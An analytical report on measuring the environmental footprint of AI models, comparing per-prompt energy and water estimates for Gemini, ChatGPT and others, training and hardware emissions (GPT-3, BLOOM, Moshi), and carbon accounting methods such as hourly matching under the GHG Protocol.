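2. They identified the machines assigned to these models and recorded the power drawn through the power supplies, separately for the AI chips and for the host computer's processor and memory.
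3. They recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle.
4. They added up the energy over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts.

The amount of electricity recorded depends on where it is measured. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) note in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* that software readings from individual components can miss some loads. Meters for a whole server or building capture more, but make it harder to tell which component used the electricity.

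For each machine and hour, Google's calculation is:

- total energy = machine power × assigned time × PUE
- overhead = machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)
- idle energy = idle power × idle time
- active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy

The active energy is then split between chips and host computers in proportion to their power draw. The published breakdown for May 2025 also covers the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, the source of the 0.10 Wh figure.

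| Wh per median text prompt | Most efficient tenth of data centres | All data centres serving Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.17 | 0.24 |

In the table, the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh comes from which data centres are counted and which equipment is counted. Counting all data centres instead of only the most efficient ones raises the chips' energy per prompt from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.4. The efficient sites keep their machines busier, so the power a machine draws regardless of load is spread over more prompts. Including the other equipment raises the figure from 0.14 to 0.24 Wh, a factor of 1.7. An analyst who started from 0.10 Wh and corrected only for the missing equipment would get just 0.17 Wh.

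Google leaves out its users' phones and computers and the networks that carry prompts to its data centres, because it does not control them. It also excludes training and data storage, and treats networking inside the data centre as negligible for text. The figure covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not image or video generation or developers' use of Gemini models through their own software.

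### Estimates from outside and figures from companies

The best-known early estimate, now outdated, was Alex de Vries's 2023 figure of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query. It assumed the older GPT-3.5 model on an earlier generation of chips and did not account for batching, in which a chip answers many requests together. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and batching saves energy because one reading serves every request in the group. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a query to a newer model on newer chips.

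Some benchmarks still measure one request at a time. AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme, does this to make models comparable, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark simulates a busy service. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the two benchmarks' energy estimates for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, differed sixfold. Outside testers also lack companies' private software and hardware improvements, so they tend to overestimate the energy use of commercial services.

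Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, put the overstatement at 4 to 20 times. They simulated commercial service with this formula:

energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

For example, a server with eight H100 chips might draw 7.1 kilowatts and produce 2,300 tokens per second across all its users. With a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer would use 0.31 Wh. Batching affects this estimate through the number of tokens per second. If the server produced a tenth as many at the same power, the answer would use ten times the energy.

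The range of 4 to 20 is based on a few comparisons with this simulation. AI Energy Score's measurement for Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted for number format, was 1.01 Wh, about 11 times the simulation's 0.09 Wh. IEA estimates for two other open models were about 4 and 21 times the simulated values. Two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B under realistic load, 0.04 and 0.05 Wh, support the correction, although most such measurements cover only the chips.

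This correction applies only to short chat queries, so dividing estimates for agents by 4 or 20 would be a mistake. The simulation fixes the input at 500 tokens and assumes that a server does not slow down on very long answers, so it probably underestimates the energy of long requests. EcoLogits also underestimates energy when it ignores the input of a coding agent.

Estimates for commercial models can also differ because the requests differ. Jegham and colleagues infer a model's hardware and energy use from how fast its public service responds. They estimate that a medium Gemini prompt, with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, uses 1.6 to 2.2 Wh. This is seven to nine times Google's figure for its median prompt, whose length Google does not disclose. For a shorter answer of 300 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same method gives 0.42 Wh, close to other estimates, so the gap for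 Gemini can't be attributed entirely to error.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, tests open models on known hardware and estimates the energy use of closed models from open ones with similar performance. It uses the same number of tokens for every model, which makes the comparison fair per token but leaves out the extra energy used by models that write longer answers. Its default PUE is the US average, which is too high for a Google service.

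Company figures tend to err the other way, because a company chooses which product to report, which average to use and what to exclude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he did not say what the figure included or how it was calculated. Multiplying it by the 2.5 billion daily queries reported in July 2025 gives an average draw of about 35 megawatts for ChatGPT, but this calculation is valid only if "average" means the mean rather than a typical query.

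| Figure | Wh | Request | Equipment counted | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, full boundary | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt | Chips, hosts, idle machines, overhead | Metered |
| Google, narrow boundary | 0.10 | Median Gemini text prompt | Chips in the most efficient data centres | Metered |
| OpenAI | 0.34 | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft researchers | 0.31 | Query with a median of 300 output tokens | Servers and overhead | Simulated on open models |
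| *How Hungry is AI?* | 1.6–2.2 | Medium Gemini prompt | Servers and overhead | Inferred from response speed |

These figures agree more closely when they cover the same kind of request and service. Bahi collected 33 estimates for a short chat answer, which range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The five that describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but this includes a share of the energy for developing the model.

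Newer company figures are scarce. Among the sources Bahi reviewed in late 2026, only Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI publish figures per query, and Mistral's cover emissions and water rather than energy. Google still cites its analysis of May 2025 on its sustainability website and notes that the energy per prompt may change with models and user behaviour. Anthropic had published no energy figures per prompt or token by August 2026, according to The Climate Brink.

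### Water per prompt

Google reports that the median Gemini prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water. Mistral reports 45 mL for a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, about 170 times as much. Elsworth and colleagues, who produced Google's figure, describe it as orders of magnitude below such estimates, but the estimates use different accounting boundaries.

Google counts only the water its data centres consume for cooling, meaning water that evaporates and does not return to the source. It multiplies the energy its computing equipment uses, about 0.22 Wh per prompt, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. Google consumes 80% of the water it withdraws, so counting withdrawals instead would give about 0.33 mL per prompt. The calculation leaves out water used by the power stations that supply the electricity and the factories that make the chips.

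Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, which it conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Such assessments normally include the water used to supply electricity and manufacture hardware. Mistral does not disclose the energy used per response, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result.

A rough calculation shows that on-site cooling is unlikely to explain the gap. At Google's rate of water use, 45 mL would correspond to 39 Wh of computing, but the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured about 0.2 Wh of chip energy for a response of similar length from Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model than Mistral's. Including the water used by power stations in Google's figure would not close the gap either. Even at 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, a deliberately high assumption, this would add only 1.2 mL, bringing the total to about 1.5 mL.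 The remaining difference could come from hardware manufacturing, less efficient serving or different accounting methods. The published figures do not show how much each contributes, so they do not establish that Gemini is 170 times more water-efficient than Le Chat.

### The fall in energy and emissions per prompt

Elsworth and colleagues attribute the 33-fold fall in energy per median Gemini prompt between May 2024 and May 2025 to better models, which cut it by a factor of 23, and busier machines, which cut it by a factor of 1.4. The two factors multiply to about 32.

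Working backwards from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh gives about 8 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024, more than the 3 Wh that de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT. The fall therefore partly reflects how inefficient the starting point was. It also compares different models, because Google's improvements include replacing large models with smaller ones trained on the large models' outputs. The median depends on which model handles the middle prompt, so it can drop suddenly when a smaller model takes over more than half of the traffic.

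The 44-fold fall in emissions combines this energy saving with a lower emissions factor for Google's electricity. That factor, which credits the company's clean-energy purchases, fell 1.4-fold, from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Together, the two changes cut emissions from electricity 47-fold. Each prompt also needed less machine time, which cut emissions from hardware and Google's own direct sources 36-fold, so combined emissions fell 44-fold.

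Without credit for clean-energy purchases, Google's emissions factor fell only 6%, from 366 to 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. On that basis, electricity emissions per prompt fell about 35-fold instead of 47-fold. Most of the reported improvement therefore came from using less energy per prompt, and the difference between 35-fold and 47-fold came from the larger credit for clean-energy purchases.

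## Adding training and hardware

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt excludes the electricity used to train Gemini. Developers rarely publish how much electricity they used to train their leading models, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Some laws also set thresholds for this number.

### From operations to energy

The estimate takes one line:

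training energy = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × power per chip

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations per second that the manufacturer quotes. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the run achieves, which is below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Power per chip includes a share of the power used by the host computer and by data-centre overhead. An eight-chip server of the kind used to train the speech model Moshi draws up to 10.2 kW, according to López-Rauhut and colleagues. That is 1.275 kW per chip, or 1.4 kW after including data-centre overhead at a PUE of 1.1.

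Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, with 40% utilisation:

1. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
2. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 69.4 million chip-hours.
3. At 1.4 kW per chip, it uses 97 million kWh, or 97 GWh.

The training run would use as much electricity as 400 billion Gemini prompts at 0.24 Wh each. The number of chips doesn't change the total energy used. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts for 29 days, and one of 25,000 would draw 35 megawatts for 116 days.

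| Input changed | Energy for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| None | 97 GWh |
| Utilisation of 50% | 78 GWh |
| Utilisation of 30% | 130 GWh |
| 1.6 kW per chip, the average implied by Moshi's assessment | 111 GWh |
| The chips that trained GPT-3 in 2020 | 410 GWh |

The last row uses inputs from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI told the researchers that each chip used to train GPT-3 ran at 24.6 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of its rated speed, and drew 330 watts, including its share of the server's power. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which gives 1,287 MWh at a PUE of 1.10.

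Rated speeds can mislead even about which chip is more efficient. Patterson and colleagues found that, in measured performance, Google's TPU v3 did twice as much work per watt as GPT-3's chip, although GPT-3's chip was rated to do 1.5 times as much as the TPU.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), which Patterson also co-wrote, reports that Google's 2019 and 2021 chips cut energy use 5.7-fold and 13.7-fold from a 2017 baseline. The forecast in its title has not held for the largest training runs, because the number of operations grew faster than efficiency. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 Amazon analysis by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, puts the largest reported final runs above 200,000 MWh, more than 150 times the figure for GPT-3.

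### The 88-fold correction

The best-known early estimate of this kind was far too high. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that one automated search for a better model design had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. Google researchers had run the search, which tried some 15,000 candidate models and found a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues, a team that included those researchers, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes.

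| Input | 2019 estimate | What Google did | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of candidate models | Large Transformer | Small Transformer | 2.3 times too high |
| Examples per training step | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times too high |
| Chips | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 | 3.3 times too high |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Grid emissions per kWh | 433 g | 431 g | Almost none |

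The first two rows come from a misunderstanding. To save time and money, the Google researchers had compared candidates on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones. Strubell and colleagues assumed that all 979 million training steps were full-size, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high.

The other rows account for a factor of 4.7, which arises because the two groups estimated different things. Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on common chips in an average data centre, for which the corrected figure is 15.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues calculated what it emitted at Google. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* attributes the 88-fold gap to data-centre efficiency, hardware and the grid, but one of these had almost no effect, and the list omits the largest cause.

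Strubell and colleagues nearly reached the right answer. Their table lists 32,623 hours on a single TPU for the same search, but they calculated emissions only for the Nvidia chips because they found no public figure for the TPU's power draw. At the 208 watts that Google later measured, those hours correspond to 3.2 tonnes of emissions.

Press reports added to the error by presenting the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model. The same paper estimates that training the large Transformer once emits 192 pounds, about 3,000 times less. Developers also do not repeat a design search for every model. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer in a single later chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times their estimate of the search's emissions.

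### Idle power and hardware in BLOOM's total

Even with better records, the total depends on what the assessor includes. *BLOOM* (2022), the developers' paper on the open language model of that name, gives an unusually complete breakdown. It reports 433 MWh and 25 tonnes for the final training run, on a French supercomputer whose electricity emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. Bashir and colleagues show how the total grows as more is included.

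| Included in BLOOM's total | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the chips' active work in the final run | 24.7 |
| Plus idle power | 39.3 |
| Plus a share of making the hardware | 50.5 |
| Plus experiments, failed runs and evaluation | 123.8 |

Idle power is what the servers draw when switched on but not computing. It made up 32% of the electricity, the chips' active work 54.5%, and shared infrastructure such as cooling and networking 13.5%. Bashir and colleagues describe the increase to 39.3 tonnes as covering both idle power and infrastructure, but by these percentages it covers only idle power. Including infrastructure would add about 6 tonnes.

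Adding idle power (14.6 tonnes) and hardware manufacturing (11.2 tonnes) roughly doubles BLOOM's training figure, from 24.7 to 50.5 tonnes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* incorrectly attributes the doubling to hardware manufacturing alone.

The error in one outside estimate was larger than the effect of any of these steps. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, against a published range of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, 22 times BLOOM's 25. GPT-3 used only three times as much electricity, but its grid was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive.

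### What counts as training

The largest step in BLOOM's table comes from work other than the final run. Development compute is all the computation spent on creating a model, including small-scale experiments, failed runs, unreleased models, synthetic training data, and the final run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock market listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Their employer, Epoch AI, had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 also went to research and experiments.

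Moshi has the most detailed breakdown, because its developer, the French laboratory Kyutai, gave López-Rauhut and colleagues its logs. The project used 3.26 million chip-hours, about 372 years on one chip. Designing and tuning the model took 71% of that time, and ablation studies (which remove one feature at a time to see if it matters) and safety tests took 11%. Failed runs took 10% and debugging 4%. Training the released version took less than 4%.

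Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier projects to build on, and few people had attempted a model that listens and speaks in real time. Final training took a larger share of the compute for the more conventional parts. It was 15.5% for the text model inside Moshi, but 0.9% for the component that converts sound into tokens. A few large runs, 13% of the total, used 89% of the compute.

Other projects report higher shares. The BLOOM team puts final training at about 37% of the project's emissions. For OLMo, a family of open models, Bashir and colleagues cite a study as finding 50%, but López-Rauhut and colleagues cite the same study as finding two thirds. A later study of newer OLMo models found 18%.

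If the final run of 97 GWh accounted for half of the energy used in development, the total would be about 190 GWh. If it accounted for only 4%, as it did for Moshi, the total would be about 2,400 GWh. The higher figure is implausible for a frontier model with a familiar design because, as Patterson and colleagues note, developers cannot afford many full-size runs and explore on smaller tasks instead. Bashir and colleagues suggest multiplying the final run's energy use by two or three for well-understood designs and by up to 25 for new ones.

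Strubell and colleagues documented the same pattern in 2019, in a less-noticed part of their paper. Developing one of their language-processing models took six months, 4,789 training jobs and 239,942 chip-hours, about 2,000 times the 120 chip-hours needed to train it once.

The start and end of development are also unclear. An experiment may inform several later models, and there is no rule for dividing its energy use and emissions among them. After release, developers keep adjusting a model with user feedback and safety training. Bashir and colleagues describe two ways to account for these updates. Treating each update as a new model keeps the accounts simple but makes the reported figure jump, while adding it to the original model's total means recalculating each request's share of that total.

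### Spreading training over use

A company's annual inventory counts training emissions in the year they occur. Including training in a figure per prompt or per token requires amortisation, which means dividing the energy or emissions of training by the total number of prompts or tokens the model will ever process.

Bashir and colleagues found that four well-known models stayed in service for 13 to 25 months. If a model that took 97 GWh to train answers 2.5 billion requests a day, the volume reported for ChatGPT in 2025, training adds 0.10 Wh to each request over 13 months of service, or 0.05 Wh over 25 months. At 100 million requests a day, training adds 2.5 Wh or 1.3 Wh, several times the energy used to serve a median Gemini prompt.

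Bashir and colleagues calculated training's share of emissions per request for a model whose training used 45,000 MWh. The share depends on how many requests the model answers each day.

| Counted as training | 10 million a day | 100 million a day | 2.5 billion a day | 10 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Final run plus research and development | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

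For a popular model, leaving out the final training run changes the estimate by a few percent, and leaving out the rest of development changes it more. Training accounts for nearly all of the footprint of a model with few users. BLOOM's public service emitted about 20 kilograms a day, so it would have needed more than three years to match the 24.7 tonnes from the final training run alone.

The paper also claims that two defensible reports on the same model can differ by a factor of more than 100 in how much of the training they assign to a request. It multiplies a factor of 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the unit and 2 for the model's lifetime. The product is 60 to 250, so the claim holds except at the low end of the range.

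*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that training a frontier model emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model processes 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, which gives 0.1 kilograms per million tokens. The company in its worked example uses 17.6 billion tokens a year, so its portion of the training emissions is 1.8 tonnes. The white paper's more detailed estimates of the company's footprint range from 3.2 to 5.4 tonnes, so training makes up between 32% and 56% of it. This percentage varies because the estimates use different figures for serving energy and for the emissions from electricity. The summary attributes the variation to uncertainty about lifetime tokens, but the training figure is 1.8 tonnes at both ends of the range.

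Changing the number of lifetime tokens has a much larger effect. Training makes up 83% of the footprint with 10 trillion tokens and 5% with a quadrillion. The figure of 10,000 tonnes for training is also uncertain. Meta's disclosure for its Llama 3.3 model, the source of that figure, excludes cooling and all server components except the AI chips. A training run that used 97 GWh at the US average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour would emit 33,000 tonnes, raising training's share of the company's footprint from 32% to about 61%.

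Coding agents make 100 trillion tokens look low. Zeke Hausfather's agent processed 3.2 billion in eight weeks. At that rate, fewer than 5,000 users would reach 100 trillion in a year. But nearly all his tokens were cached text that the model reread, which takes little computation, and dividing training equally among tokens would assign most of it to these. Bashir and colleagues suggest reporting a second figure based on computing time, which follows the work done more closely but is harder to forecast.

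When lifetime use is secret, an analyst could instead divide a year's development energy by the same year's serving energy. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. If a dollar bought the same amount of electricity for both, development would add 1.5 watt-hours to each watt-hour of serving. This method requires no forecast, but it attributes the energy used to develop future models to today's users, and it raises the estimate for a fast-growing laboratory's service.

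### Early retirement, open models and distillation

Developers cannot know a model's lifetime use when they release it, because a competitor may make it obsolete within months. Suppose a developer spreads 97 GWh of training energy over an expected 24 months of steady use but retires the model after 12. Half of that energy has then not been assigned to any request. Bashir and colleagues propose that developers start with a cautious forecast, revise it every quarter or year, and at retirement divide the full amount by the number of requests the model actually served. In this example, the final estimate of training energy per request would be twice the original. Customers who had used the original estimate in their inventories would have understated their emissions.

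Nobody knows the total use of a model that anyone can download. If every company that runs such a model reports all the emissions from training it, the accounts include the same emissions thousands of times, and if none does, the accounts omit them. Bashir and colleagues list three possible conventions, none of which is established: only the original developer reports training, the developer publishes an amount of training emissions per download or per call, or each user declares a fraction and explains it.

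Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", raises a similar problem. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends attributing to the student the energy the teacher used to produce those outputs, but not the energy used to train the teacher. It compares this with recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes emissions from reprocessing but not from the original smelting.

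At the white paper's default of 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, a teacher that writes a trillion tokens uses about 1 GWh, so if training the teacher took 97 GWh, the student would take on roughly 1% of that. The rule favors developers who reuse models they already have. But if a developer builds a teacher only to train students and never releases it, the teacher serves no user requests, and its training energy would be missing from every per-prompt figure.

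Until developers agree on such rules, the white paper proposes reporting training on a separate line, so that the most uncertain number in the estimate does not obscure the rest. Meta already publishes chip-hours, hardware type and tonnes of emissions for its Llama models, which lets customers recalculate the emissions with their own assumptions. A separate line also lets researchers include training in an attributional study and leave it out of a consequential study of one more prompt.

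### Emissions from making the hardware

Assessors spread embodied emissions over the hours that hardware is in use. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that Moshi's servers last four years and are busy 60% of the time, or about 21,000 hours. Moshi's 3.26 million chip-hours therefore used up the equivalent of 155 AI chips, which at 270 kilograms per chip comes to 42 tonnes. Memory adds 36 tonnes, and the remaining parts bring the total to 105 tonnes, so counting only the AI chips would miss 60% of the emissions. Assuming a six-year lifespan, as Amazon's cloud division does for its server racks, would cut the total by a third.

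Hardware accounts for 105 tonnes, or 33%, of Moshi's footprint. Its share is this high largely because French electricity is so clean. If the same hardware ran on the average US grid, generating its electricity would emit about 2,000 tonnes, and the hardware's share would fall to 5%.

Published claims about this share conflict. A life-cycle study of Google's AI hardware found that operating the hardware causes 70% to 90% of its emissions. *Chasing Carbon*, a 2021 paper by Udit Gupta and colleagues that relied on company reports, found that most of cloud companies' emissions come from construction, infrastructure and hardware manufacturing. David Patterson, a co-author of the Google study, explains the disagreement in a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects.

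Life-cycle studies spread manufacturing emissions over the hardware's life, while company reports generally count them all in the year of purchase. Many companies also buy certificates that lower the reported emissions from their electricity. Suppose making a company's servers emitted 100 tonnes, and the servers run for four years on electricity that emits 100 tonnes a year. Before any certificates are applied, the life-cycle method gives 125 tonnes a year, while the company method gives 200 tonnes in the first year and 100 in each of the next three.

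| Accounting method | Hardware | Electricity | Operation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle study, per year | 25 t | 100 t | 80% |
| Company report, year of purchase | 100 t | 100 t | 50% |
| The same report, with certificates for 90% of electricity | 100 t | 10 t | 9% |

Counting manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase makes a difference only while a company is expanding. A company that just replaced a quarter of its servers every year would report 25 tonnes for hardware under either method. But cloud companies have been expanding quickly, so manufacturing makes up a large share of the emissions they report.

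Patterson adds that the reports include offices and consumer devices, and that the 2021 paper covered storage and general-purpose servers, which use less power than AI servers. His own study is the better guide to the share for AI hardware, although Google staff assessed Google's machines. Other evidence roughly agrees with it. Bashir and colleagues cite a hardware share of 14.5% from Mistral's life-cycle assessment. Moshi's share is 33%, but its electricity came from a very clean grid, which raises the hardware share. If 90% of data centres' energy were carbon-free, Patterson expects operation to fall to between 40% and 50% of total emissions.

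Carbon emissions are a poor indicator of hardware's other environmental impacts. López-Rauhut and colleagues also measured the depletion of minerals and metals, which assessors express as an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element. Moshi's total was 8 kilograms, the same as for making 6,566 smartphones, and manufacturing caused 97% of it. The servers' power supplies contributed the most, ahead of memory and AI chips. Cleaner electricity would barely change this total, but using the servers for longer would reduce it.

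Moshi's development also consumed 19 million litres of water, nearly all of it at the power plants that supplied the electricity. In Poland, the same work would have emitted 15 times as much carbon from electricity but consumed about a third of the water, because France relies on nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which consume more water than Poland's coal and gas plants. The water total excludes chip manufacturing, which uses large amounts of ultrapure water. Sophia Falk and colleagues have studied this use for Nvidia's A100 chip, but López-Rauhut and colleagues did not think they could apply such results to the individual parts of Moshi's servers.

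## Converting electricity into reported emissions

A megawatt-hour (MWh) that Google used in 2023 counts as 366, 212 or 135 kilograms of CO2e, depending on the accounting method. All three figures are from David Patterson's post for SIGARCH. The methods use different rules for assigning power plants' emissions to Google.

### Grid averages, contracts and certificates

The GHG Protocol's current rules for purchased electricity date from 2015 and require most large buyers to report two totals, according to its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the contracts and certificates the company bought.

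A registry issues one energy attribute certificate for every megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and whoever holds the certificate may claim that megawatt-hour as clean. A wind farm can sell the certificate to the buyer of the electricity, as a bundled certificate, or sell it separately, as an unbundled certificate, to another customer who may be across the continent.

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity at an agreed price, usually with the certificates. In a virtual agreement, the plant sells its electricity on its local market, and the parties settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price in cash. The buyer gets the certificates but still gets its electricity from its usual supplier. Whether any of these purchases leads to new clean plants is a separate, consequential question.

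Market-based totals add up correctly only if other users don't also count the clean electricity that certificate holders have claimed. The grid in the permit example supplies 100 TWh a year, 60 TWh of it clean, and emits 16 Mt. If companies hold certificates for 30 TWh, they report zero emissions for it, and all 16 Mt must be assigned to the other 70 TWh. That is 229 grams per kilowatt-hour, a figure known as the residual mix. If the other users keep applying the grid average of 160 grams, they report 11.2 Mt, and nobody reports the remaining 4.8 Mt in market-based accounts. The current rules allow them to use the grid average where no residual mix is available.

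### One megawatt-hour under three methods

Google's lowest figure, 135 kilograms, comes from the standard market-based method, which counts clean electricity from any hour of the year and anywhere in a large market, such as the United States and Canada together. The middle figure comes from a stricter method that Google calls 24/7 carbon-free energy. It counts a clean megawatt-hour only if a plant delivered it to the same local grid in the same hour that Google used it. In the continental United States, a local grid is the area managed by one of 66 balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal.

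The table applies the three factors to a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh and to the training run of 97 GWh worked out earlier.

| Method | Clean purchases that count | Per MWh | One prompt | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | None | 366 kg | 0.088 g | 35,500 t |
| Local hourly matching | Same hour, same local grid | 212 kg | 0.051 g | 20,600 t |
| Market-based | Same year, same broad market | 135 kg | 0.032 g | 13,100 t |

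Google's clean power purchases lower its reported emissions by 231 kilograms per megawatt-hour under the market-based method and by 154 under local hourly matching. A third of the market-based reduction therefore depends on clean power generated at another hour or in another place.

The timing of electricity use and generation matters. Suppose that over one day a data centre uses 1 MWh every hour on a grid that always emits 400 kilograms per MWh. Its operator buys 24 certificates from solar panels that generate 3 MWh an hour for eight hours.

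- Location-based, the day's emissions are 24 × 400 = 9,600 kilograms.
- With annual matching, 24 certificates cover 24 MWh and the emissions are zero.
- With hourly matching, the certificates cover only the eight sunny hours, and the other 16 MWh emit 6,400 kilograms.

The operator cannot use its 16 leftover certificates. To reach zero, it would have to buy power for the other hours from wind, nuclear or hydroelectric plants, or from batteries charged by the panels.

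### What the large technology companies report

Patterson compares five companies' 2023 emissions under both methods and includes the Financial Times's figures for how much of their energy they covered with unbundled certificates. The totals include offices, warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

| Company | Unbundled certificates, share of energy | Location-based | Market-based | Reduction |
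|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58% | 15.7 Mt | 2.8 Mt | 82% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 8.1 Mt | 0.4 Mt | 95% |
| Apple | 9% | 1.2 Mt | 0.003 Mt | almost 100% |
| Meta | 6% | 5.1 Mt | 0.002 Mt | almost 100% |
| Google | 0% | 9.3 Mt | 3.4 Mt | 63% |

The identification of Meta is an inference. Google's row is more certain, because Patterson writes that the company does not use unbundled certificates, and because 3.4 is about 37% of 9.3, just as 135 is about 37% of 366.

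Together the five companies report 39.4 Mt of location-based emissions and 6.6 Mt of market-based emissions. Amazon has by far the highest location-based emissions, but Google has the highest market-based emissions. A customer who chose a supplier by market-based totals would be partly rewarding purchases of unbundled certificates, which Patterson says barely reduce emissions. These certificates are cheap and available from anywhere on the continent at any time of year, so they give local utilities little reason to invest in clean power.

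Patterson is a distinguished engineer at Google, and the comparison favours Google's way of buying power. If each unbundled certificate cancels the average emissions of a company's electricity, excluding these certificates would raise Amazon's market-based total from 2.8 to about 11.9 Mt and Microsoft's from 0.4 to about 4.7 Mt, while Google's would stay at 3.4 Mt. Microsoft has since announced that it will stop buying unbundled certificates.

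More recent reports show the same divergence. Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power, but its emissions still rose (Holder, 2026, *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*). Both can be true because certificates reduce only the reported emissions from purchased energy, not those from building data centres, making servers or driving delivery vans. Google's location-based factor was 2.7 times its market-based factor in 2023. The ratio had grown to 3.7 in the factors Google used for its prompt of May 2025 (345 and 94 grams per kilowatt-hour).

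### The proposal to require hourly matching

The GHG Protocol began revising its Scope 2 rules in 2022. A working group of about 45 specialists spent two years on a draft, and the organisation's Independent Standards Board unanimously backed hourly matching in May 2025 (GHG Protocol, *Summary of ISB Meeting*, 2025). The draft keeps both the location-based and market-based methods but changes what a company may claim under the market-based one.

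A large company would have to match its certificates to its consumption hour by hour. The clean plant would also have to be able to deliver power to where the company uses it, a condition called deliverability. This usually means the plant is in the same grid region. For a plant outside that region, Mondaq's *Proposed Scope 2 GHG Emissions Guidance* mentions evidence such as transmission prices or contracts that prove physical delivery.

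GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* describes several measures to make this workable:

- Companies below a threshold, set by electricity use in a region or by company size, could keep matching annually. An initial analysis found that this would exempt most of the companies that report to CDP, a disclosure organisation, while hourly matching would still apply to the vast majority of electricity use.
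- Companies without hourly meter data could estimate it from standard load profiles. The simplest spreads a site's use evenly over every hour, which suits a data centre that runs at a steady load better than an office that empties at night.
- A legacy clause would let companies go on using existing long-term contracts that do not meet the new conditions.
- The requirements would take effect in stages over several years.

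Two less-noticed changes affect electricity that certificates do not cover. Where a law or public money supports a clean plant, each customer could claim only a proportional share of its output, so a data-centre operator could not buy all of it for its own accounts. For uncovered electricity, companies would have to use the residual mix instead of the grid average, or a fossil-fuel factor where no residual mix exists.

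On the simple grid, using the residual mix puts the missing 4.8 Mt back into the accounts. The fossil-fuel fallback, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, would count the 70 TWh of uncovered electricity as 28 Mt, although the whole grid emits only 16 Mt. This would give companies a reason to press for residual-mix data, but totals calculated with the fallback would not match the grid's actual emissions.

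### The dispute over hourly matching

Supporters of hourly matching argue first that it is more accurate. Without storage, solar power generated at noon cannot be used at midnight, so an annual claim can credit a company with electricity it could not have consumed. The GHG Protocol acknowledges that hourly matching is also a compromise, because grid operators adjust the output of power plants every few minutes.

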